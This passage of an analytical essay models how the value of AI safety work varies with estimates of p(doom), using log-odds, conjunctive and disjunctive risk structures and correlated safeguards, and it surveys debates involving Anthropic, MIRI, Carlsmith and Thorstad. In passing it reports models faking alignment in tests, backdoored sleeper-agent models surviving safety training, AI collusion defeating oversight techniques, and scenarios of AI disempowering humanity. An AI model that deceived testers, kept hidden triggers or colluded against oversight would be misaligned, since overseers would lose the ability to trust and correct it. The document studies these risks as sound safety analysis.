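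This evidence is less helpful for alignment. A nuclear near-miss is some evidence about nuclear war but little evidence about whether people can control a superintelligent AI, and if technology stalled, we would avoid the alignment problem without solving it. Forethought thinks AI takeover might prove as easy to avoid as the millennium bug, but it also can't rule out that anyone who builds superintelligent AI dooms us all. Someone thinking only about alignment might therefore reasonably apply a penalty closer to the one for flourishing.

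Even a 60% penalty is modest, because estimates of how much a given research project helps can easily differ by more than a factor of ten. Forethought was surprised by how little the expected effect falls for distributions that look almost entirely predetermined. For the effect to fall by 90% at a p(doom) of 50%, someone would have to hold a view such as 45% credence that success is impossible, 45% that it is guaranteed, and only 10% that it is a toss-up.

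### When work helps more in some cases than in others

The formula assumes that α is the same for every p. Forethought warns that if α varies with p, we can't take it outside the average and must multiply α by p(1 − p) for each possible p before averaging. It recommends the model only when we can define a unit of work and expect that unit to shift the log-odds by about the same amount in every case.

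Incremental alignment engineering may well fail this test. If alignment is nearly impossible, better training and testing might not address the real obstacles. In the example with a third of credence each on 5%, 50% and 95%, suppose that the work achieves nothing in the 5% case. The average falls only from 0.115 to 0.099, because that case contributed little to it. If the work instead achieves nothing in the 50% case, the average falls to 0.032. The case for incremental methods is therefore only slightly weaker if they are useless against the hardest version of the problem, and it depends much more on whether they would help if success were about as likely as failure.

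The variation could also favour the hard case. If hardly anyone is working on methods suited to it, a unit of work on them might shift the log-odds five times as far. The average then rises to 0.178, and the 5% case accounts for 44% of it.

Cotton-Barratt had the original idea for the hidden-difficulty model, but its formula fails in his earlier model, where each problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty. For any given amount of work, p is then either 0 or 1, so the formula gives an expected marginal effect of zero. Yet doubling the work from 10 units to 20 could add 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If the difficulty is 15, for example, the extra work raises p from 0 to 1, which no finite shift in log-odds can do.

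So someone may believe that alignment is bound either to succeed or to fail at the present level of effort, and still have a good reason to increase that effort, depending on how likely they think the extra work is to change the outcome. The formula applies to someone who thinks more work would not change the outcome.

### Acting on favourable assumptions

A person who is nearly certain of doom might still be wrong about how alignment works. Suppose a pessimist's theory implies a 0.1% chance of success, but the pessimist gives a 2% probability to the theory being badly mistaken and the chance really being 50%. Allowing for that possibility lowers their p(doom) only from 99.9% to 98.9%, but it raises the value of one bit of progress from 0.10 to 0.43 percentage points. The unlikely case in which the theory is wrong accounts for 77% of that value.

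Such a pessimist could sensibly choose work that would help only in that case, such as developing a better training method that would be enough if today's methods nearly suffice. Someone who only counted bits would see no reason to prefer that work.

Yudkowsky has attacked an argument that sounds similar. When he proposed counting in bits in 2022, he imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world that almost certainly won't work. This person reasons that everyone will die if the scheme fails, so they may as well act as if it will succeed. Yudkowsky replied that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away each unpleasant fact they meet for the same reason, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. For example, if four independent assumptions each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four are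 true is only 0.8%.

Yudkowsky also expected errors in our understanding to make the problem harder more often than easier. If you are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than you feared. A lucky surprise might still come, but it probably won't be the one someone has bet on. The people able to use it would be those who had kept an accurate view of their situation and built up skills and resources. Desperate schemes take resources away from that work, and he thought most of them do active harm.

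The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) with an analogy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to limit the losses, which nearly always ends in defeat, or can work out which cards might still win the game, known as outs, and play as if one of them will come. The player can do this while accepting that defeat is likely.

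Ladish regarded this as the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more motivating name. He agreed that people shouldn't assume whatever makes them comfortable. But any plan that leads to survival probably needs several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen. Someone who has no outs should look for some, such as new alignment strategies or ways to gain time.

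Readers objected that a Magic player can often list every out, while nobody can do so for AI. A person who sees only one way to survive may take drastic steps that would be reasonable if it were the only way, and so ruin other ways they never noticed. One reader added that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few such people could outweigh the good done by the rest. Ladish agreed that this was a fair worry, but thought that too few people were trying to make good plans at all. He said that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things that an out might require.

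Much of this dispute goes away if people weight the favourable case by its probability. Forethought advises people working on one of several factors that multiply together to act as if they were optimistic about the others. Suppose we avoid catastrophe only if researchers find adequate safety methods and companies use them, and there is a 30% chance that companies would use them. Project A raises the chance of finding adequate methods by 2 percentage points whether or not companies would use them. Project B raises it by 4 points, but only if companies would use them. Although Project A raises the chance of finding adequate methods more on average (2 points against 1.2), Project B raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe more (1.2 points against 0.6).

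In choosing between A and B, we can assume that companies will cooperate, because the 30% applies equally to both. We can't assume this when we compare B with a campaign to make companies more careful, or when B has side effects. If B also sped up AI development, it might do harm in the worlds where companies ignore the safety methods. Dismissing that harm because everyone in those worlds would die anyway assumes that nobody else could have saved them.

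### Anthropic's three scenarios

An organisation can also divide its work between the possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself to follow written principles. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

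Anthropic did not assume that any one of these scenarios was true. It expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario, but wanted its portfolio to be useful in the others too. If the pessimistic scenario is true, its aim is to gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe and to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the best response might be to work collectively on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

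Soon after the document appeared, an Anthropic researcher declined to give official probabilities but said that the staff's views averaged out to roughly a uniform distribution, since there was little evidence either way. This resembles the example with a third of credence on each case, and the hidden-difficulty model supports the company's emphasis on the middle case. The researcher added that a one-third chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying, and that much of Anthropic's research at the time targeted relatively optimistic cases, where raising the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30% seemed easy.

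A split credence also makes it valuable to find out which case is true, just as the lobbyist would like to know the mayor's position. Finding out is difficult for alignment. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. A model that passes even very hard tests might be safe, or it might be good at deceiving its testers. Anthropic hoped that researchers could eventually use interpretability to tell the two apart.

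Critics replied that work suited to one scenario can do harm in another. Anthropic builds models near the frontier of capability, partly because it thinks safety researchers need to study them. Building them may be harmless if alignment is easy, but it brings the danger closer if alignment is nearly impossible. One critic complained that a company with a uniform distribution over the difficulty of alignment can justify almost anything by appealing to whichever scenario suits it. Another pointed out that if several companies each estimate the difficulty with some error, the one that errs most toward optimism will be the most willing to speed up development.

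On the logistic curve, making conditions slightly worse lowers a 5% chance of success very little. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because the 5% is only the chance that alignment succeeds. Humanity might also survive a pessimistic scenario by agreeing not to build the technology, and the chance of that could be middling. Suppose that the three scenarios are equally likely, and that Anthropic's work adds 6 percentage points to the chance of survival in the intermediate one and nothing in the optimistic one. If the race it contributes to also lowers the chance of an agreement in the pessimistic scenario from 40% to 30%, the overall chance of survival falls by about 1.3 points. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a portfolio can do more harm than good even if its alignment research is useful.

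Anthropic doesn't appear to have formally revised the three scenarios, and as of mid-2026 the document carried no notice of a change. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said in July 2025 that alignment methods seemed to be working, which counted against the pessimistic scenario, but that models had pretended to be aligned in laboratory tests, which counted against the optimistic one. He thought the middle scenario was most likely. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

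Hubinger, posting as evhub in November 2025, was more cautious. He argued that the alignment failures seen so far were the easy kind, because people could still read what a model had done and see that something was wrong. He would expect this whether alignment as a whole was as hard as making steam engines safe or as hard as the Apollo programme, so it was little evidence against the harder case. As a rough illustration, suppose the good behaviour of current models had a 90% chance of occurring if alignment is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. Someone who began at 50% for each should then move only to 60% for easy and 40% for hard.

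The company's public advice has moved closer to what it recommended for near-pessimistic scenarios, although it wants to slow progress, not halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a claim that α is large, but it is compatible with a split credence, because careful developers might change the odds a great deal if alignment is moderately hard and hardly at all if it is nearly impossible.

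The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes this criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, but that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the company looks great if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

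Anthropic's plan for the harder scenarios also needs time between the discovery that its methods are failing and the arrival of systems it can't control. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing and using its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 thinks this might be the best strategy if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but expects the lead to be less than a month.

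## How separate safety problems and safeguards combine

In the models so far, survival depends on one problem with a single chance of success. In practice we may have to solve several problems, such as aligning AI systems, keeping reckless people from using them and coordinating the companies that build them. We may also have several safeguards, any one of which could prevent a catastrophe. A small improvement tends to be worth more to optimists when we have to solve every problem, and more to pessimists when any one safeguard would be enough.

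### When every problem must be solved

Suppose we avoid catastrophe only if we solve five problems, and we have an independent 70% chance of solving each. The chance of solving all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If more work raises the chance for one problem to 90%, the overall chance becomes 22%, a gain of about 5 percentage points. Now suppose we have only a 30% chance of solving each. The overall chance is 0.24%, and raising the chance for one problem to 50% increases it to 0.41%. Both improvements add 20 points to one problem, but the first increases the overall chance by about 30 times as much.

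The gain is those 20 points multiplied by the chance of solving the other four problems, because work on one problem changes the outcome only if people solve the rest. That chance is 24% in the optimistic case and 0.8% in the pessimistic one. A pessimist is therefore right to expect little from work on one problem while the others stay as they are. If other people had already raised the chance of solving each of the other four from 30% to 50%, the same work would add 1.25 points, nearly eight times as much as in the pessimistic case.

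When a good outcome requires solving every problem, there is also a limit to what alignment alone can achieve. If there is only a 20% chance that everything else goes well, a complete solution to alignment still leaves an 80% risk. Raising the chance of solving one problem by ten percentage points usually helps most if that problem is the least likely to be solved. For example, if four problems each have a 90% chance of being solved and a fifth has a 20% chance, ten more points on the fifth raise the overall chance of success from 13% to 20%, while ten more on one of the others raise it only to 15%.

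In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argues that survival is conjunctive, which means that several things must go right together. His case for ruin is therefore disjunctive, since any one of several failures would be enough. Among other things, he thinks a leading developer needs enough time to build an aligned system and use it to protect the world, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the developer must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure.

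The forum post *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023) uses the same structure to dismiss incremental progress. Its author estimates about a 90% chance of doom if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and names four unsolved problems: specifying the right goals, getting a system to adopt them, preventing misuse, and coordinating many developers. A method that helps with one or two of these leaves the others unsolved. The author wrote that the 29% improvement in alignment OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 was "not going to cut it".

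A commenter objected that anyone making such an argument has to show, for each problem, that failing at it would probably be fatal even if people solved the other three. The post's author answered that none of the four was anywhere near solved, which makes failure more likely but not more deadly. In the example with five problems, each with a 30% chance of being solved, the chance of survival would be about 12% instead of 0.24% if each failure were fatal only half the time.

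A long list of dangers doesn't imply a high risk either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Survival requires preventing all five, but if each had an independent 1% chance, we would still have about a 95% chance of avoiding them all.

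Safety problems are unlikely to be independent. Soares accepts this, and says that humanity's general competence affects nearly all of his requirements. Suppose survival requires solving five problems, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is competent, it has a 90% chance of solving each problem, and otherwise it has a 30% chance. The average chance per problem is 36%, so treating the problems as independent gives a 0.6% chance of survival. The correct figure is 6.1%, because a civilisation able to solve one problem can probably solve the others. Almost all of this chance comes from the competent case, so work on a single problem is most likely to make a difference there. Soares is pessimistic because he thinks that case is unlikely, citing the American government's response to COVID.

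### When any one safeguard is enough

Safety engineers often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If three independent safeguards each miss half of the failures that reach them, they leave 12.5% of the initial risk, and a fourth reduces this to 6.25%. The fourth safeguard lowers the risk from 10% to 5% for someone who thinks it would be 80% without safeguards, and from 1% to 0.5% for someone who thinks it would be 8%.

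Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this model to humanity's prospects over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that leave us unharmed.
- We can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

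They call these technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Doom happens only if all four fail. Their definition of doom covers extinction, near-extinction and people losing the ability to control their own lives.

The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that people usually assume humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong, whereas the three philosophers assume destruction and ask what could save us. This pessimistic-sounding starting point can still give a low probability of doom. If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones fail, the probability of doom is only 6.25%.

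Cappelen and colleagues calculate p(doom) for several imaginary people. The last two columns of the table add ten percentage points to each person's estimate of the chance that alignment will work if both plateaus fail.

| Person | Chances for the two plateaus, alignment and oversight | p(doom) | With better alignment | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% each | 65.6% | 58.3% | 7.3 |
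| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 41.9% | 6.0 |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 17.3% | 4.3 |
| Moderate optimist | 50% each | 6.3% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| Strong optimist | 90% each | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01 |

The pessimist gains most because a safeguard changes the outcome only when all the others fail. There is a 73% chance that the pessimist's other three ways of surviving will all fail, but only a 0.1% chance that the strong optimist's will. Among the first three people in the table, the believer in alignment has the most faith in the method but gains the least from improving it.

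One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened into banning more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that can bypass the technology destroys humanity. They don't conclude that we should allow accidents, since preventing any one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But if an advance led the believer in a ban to raise their estimate for alignment from 20% to 30% and lower their estimate for a ban from 30% to 20%, their p(doom) would stay at 47.9%.

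### Safeguards that fail together

If all the safeguards miss the same half of the dangerous cases, three safeguards leave 50% of the initial risk, and adding a fourth does not reduce it further. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

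Even a small shared weakness can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose the ten safeguards fail independently, except under one condition that has a 1% chance of occurring and would defeat them all. The total risk is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than with full independence. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, but one that worked half the time under that condition would halve it.

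Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques to see which conditions might defeat each of them. The table shows their assessment of five:

- training on human feedback
- training on feedback from another AI
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own

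| Could this defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay extra for safety | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
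| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Human and AI feedback share five weaknesses. A sixth technique, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, has the same listed weaknesses as AI feedback. All three are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, so they suit incremental engineering. Someone who thinks most of the remaining risk comes from models that pretend to be aligned will expect little from better versions of these methods, whether their p(doom) is high or low.

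Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, which is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although they know of no highly capable general system with debate built in. They also argue that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose the existing safeguards fail in 10% of cases. Adding a technique that fails in 5% of all cases, all of them among that 10%, leaves a risk of 5%. Adding one that fails in 30% of cases, but independently of the existing safeguards, leaves a risk of 3%.

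Dung and Mai based the table on reasoning about the techniques, not on measurements of how often they fail together, and they call the analysis exploratory. A "yes" means only that the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. There is some experimental evidence of joint failure, however. In a 2024 experiment they cite, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove the hidden behaviour, even in combination.

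### Three ways an improvement can act on risk

A new independent safeguard removes a fixed fraction of the risk. Halving the risk lowers it by 40 percentage points if it starts at 80%, but by only 5 if it starts at 10%, so the safeguard is worth more to a pessimist. When several safety problems must all be solved, making one of them more likely to be solved multiplies the overall chance of success by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.1, a 20% chance of success rises by 2 points and a 90% chance by 9, so the improvement is worth more to an optimist. An improvement that multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, as on the logistic curve, is worth most when the risk is intermediate.

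The table compares three improvements that would each lower a p(doom) of 50% by 5 points.

| What the improvement does | Gain at a p(doom) of 90% | At 50% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 9 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Multiplies the chance of success by 1.1 | 1 point | 5 points | 9 points |
| Multiplies the odds of success by 1.22 | 2 points | 5 points | 1.7 points |

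Two people who both put p(doom) at 90% could therefore disagree ninefold about the value of a project if one sees it as an extra safeguard and the other sees it as one of several steps that must all succeed. For example, one might expect a better test for deceptive models to prevent a tenth of the disasters that would otherwise happen. The other might think that catching a deceptive model achieves nothing unless the company then stops using it, competitors do the same, and somebody works out how to build a better model.

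Real plans often combine the two structures. Suppose we must solve two problems, and each has two independent safeguards that each work half the time. The chance of solving each problem is 75%, so the chance of solving both is 56%. Adding a third such safeguard against one problem halves the risk from that problem and raises the overall chance to 66%. If the other problem had only a 10% chance of being solved, the same safeguard would add 1.25 percentage points instead of about 9.

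### How many steps to count

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a conjunctive argument for catastrophe. He estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to misaligned AI, in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Six things have to happen:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at powerful tasks (65%).
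2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage (65%).
5. They go on to disempower all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six steps.

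In this argument, humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of the six steps fails to occur, so each step offers a separate safeguard. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave rough probabilities for the steps: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or 69% overall. If alignment work lowered the third probability by ten percentage points, Carlsmith's total would fall by 1.3 points and Soares's by 7.7. The pessimist again has more to gain from the work, if he believes it could lower the third probability that much.

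Soares thought that splitting the argument into six steps was itself misleading. People who try to seem reasonably uncertain choose probabilities near 50%, and multiplying six of these gives about 1 in 64, compared with about 1 in 8 for three. His own estimate rose from 69% to 77% when he used a three-step version of the argument, and he suspected that even 77% was too low.

MIRI researchers call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* traces it to August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at best a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, but Silver's numbers implied at most 25%. Winning the early stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than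 Silver had thought, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

The other common mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that many separate advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would each be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans at science. If so, ruling out one of them would barely lower the probability.

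Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many steps. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, is as unlikely as multiplying the probabilities suggests. The skill is to divide an argument where its parts are separate and to make any common cause its own premise. He thought that the arrival of powerful AI, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope were distinct enough to need separate estimates.

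Soares also showed how a conjunctive argument for survival might look. In the example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if one or more of the conditions failed. If it still had a 20% chance in those cases, its overall chance would be 38%.

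The charge applies to pessimists as well. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist named Doomimir says that two dozen things may change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people won't get them all right on the first critical try. An optimist named Simplicia replies that 24 independent steps at 95% each give only a 29% chance of success, and that a 90% chance would require 99.6% on each step, which sounds absurdly confident. The same reasoning would rule out image generators that people enjoy, since they would have to learn separately about hands, birds and pleasing colours. Such generators do exist, and a single learning process handles all of these together.

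A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that multiplying probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The commenter also suggested that if a developer keeps fixing problems only after they occur, this is evidence that it will fail to prevent the next one, but that we can be somewhat more hopeful if it has repeatedly prevented problems while the stakes were low. So two teams could have equally well-behaved models today but different chances of handling a problem that nobody can fix afterwards.

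*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that adding up many possible disasters can exaggerate risk in a similar way. The probabilities of ten dangers at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65% if they are independent and only 10% if they always happen together.

The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them, a 70% chance that better methods work if that fails, a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that AI can't defeat humanity even if the other safeguards fail.

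Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objected that Bentham's Bulldog had not updated enough on the failure of each earlier stage. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than we thought, so better methods are also less likely to work. Lowering the estimated chance that those methods work from 70% to 30% would raise the total risk from 2.6% to 6%. Adding ten percentage points to that chance would reduce the total risk by 0.9 points under either estimate, so the same improvement would be equally valuable.

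### Equal risks with different weak points

Two people can even agree on the steps and the total risk but differ about which step to work on. Growiec and Prettner divide p(doom) into four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives in the period considered with probability p₁, and takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If they are aligned at first, p₄ is the probability that it can't correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. Either kind of failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

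p(doom) = p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄].

The table applies the formula to several sets of invented numbers, three of which give totals between 15% and 20%. For each set, the last three columns show how far p(doom) falls if we lower one of the probabilities by ten percentage points.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Takeover less likely (p₂) | Initial misalignment less likely (p₃) | Uncorrectable goals less likely (p₄) |
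|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 18.8% | 3.8 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 19.5% | 6.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15.2% | 1.9 points | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |

In the second row, reducing the chance of a takeover lowers the total risk more than four times as much as the same reduction in initial misalignment. Better alignment helps less there because an AI that starts with good goals still has a 50% chance of being unable to correct them later. In the third row, takeover is likely but the AI will probably be aligned and correctable, so removing either of the last two dangers would nearly halve the total risk. However, a ten-point reduction would be much harder to achieve in that row because it would require eliminating the danger completely. Lowering p₃ from 10% to 5% would reduce the risk by 3.6 points. That is still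 more than twice the effect of the full ten-point reduction in the second row.

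## What a reduction in risk is worth, compared with slowing AI down

Whether a project is the best use of effort depends on how far it would lower p(doom), how much of a future the survivors could expect, and how much the same effort would achieve by slowing AI down.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that lowering existential risk from all causes by a percentage point is worth less if the risk is high. This is the opposite of the common view that a high risk this century, such as one in five, makes reducing it overwhelmingly important.

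His simplest model, adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord, has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

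At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries like ours, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Cutting this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises our chance of surviving this century by fr. If we survive it, this century and all later ones have an expected value of v/r, where v is the value of one century. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first cut is ten times as likely to save us, but the future it saves is expected to be a tenth as long.

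If the risk is r, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r. That is 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%, so the cut is worth a tenth as much to someone who holds the higher estimate.

Thorstad also considers futures that improve with time. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% and 50v if it is 0.2%. Faster growth widens the gap. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only 0.56v if the risk is 20%.

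### A single dangerous transition

These results depend on the danger never passing. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity this century needn't think later centuries will be equally dangerous. They may see the arrival of superintelligent AI as a single transition, with much lower risk afterwards if we survive it.

Thorstad has a model for this too. The risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. If V is the value of the safe future that follows, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

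fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)V.

If only one century is dangerous, N is 1 and this simplifies to fr(v + V). Since fr is the number of percentage points removed, each point is now worth the same at every level of risk. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, v + V is 1,000v and one point is worth 10v, which is 200 times what it was worth to the pessimist who expected a 20% risk every century for ever.

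The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The first row follows from the simplified formula, and the others are Thorstad's figures.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
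| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to be short and the safety afterwards has to last. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either. People think the risk is high now because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will probably be more powerful still. He examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall anyway:

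- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk. Even if the nations acted as one, he estimates, a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as it has now.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. The best model of this, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.
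- Humanity may spread to other planets. This would help against asteroids, but a superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth would hardly be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

He sets aside the most relevant reason here, that AI itself might end the danger, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, successful alignment would lower the risk after this century as well as during it. If people survived this century because nobody built superintelligent AI, the later risk would not fall in this way, and whoever built it later would still face the danger.

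This story matters even if we aren't confident in it. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a risk of 20% per century forever, should value a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at about 1.05v, which is 21 times its value without that possibility. But they still need some reason to expect the risk to stay at 0.1% per century for about 100,000 years.

Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives avoids all this because he counts only people alive now. The figure would be the same if a different catastrophe were likely to end humanity in the next century. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today may justify the cost of some projects. His argument challenges the claim that reducing risk is astronomically more important than fighting poverty, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a good safety project is worth its cost.

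### Engineering or delay at three levels of risk

Seth Herd's argument was that if alignment is very hard we must stop, and that if it is easier we should mainly work on alignment. A small comparison shows what someone has to believe for this to follow. Suppose that:

- One unit of engineering multiplies the odds of success by 1.25, which is about a third of a bit.
- Delaying superintelligent AI by one year allows another year of safety work but adds a 0.1% chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime.
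- The extra year of safety work either removes a tenth of the AI risk or multiplies the odds of success by 1.25.

The table gives the rise in humanity's chance of survival, in percentage points.

| p(doom) | One unit of engineering | One year's delay, if it removes a tenth of the risk | One year's delay, if it multiplies the odds by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
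| 95% | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.2 |

If a year of delay removes a tenth of the risk, Herd appears to be right. Delay is then eight times as good as engineering when the risk is 95%, and half as good when it is 10%. If a year of delay instead multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a fixed factor, the two are nearly equal at every level of risk.

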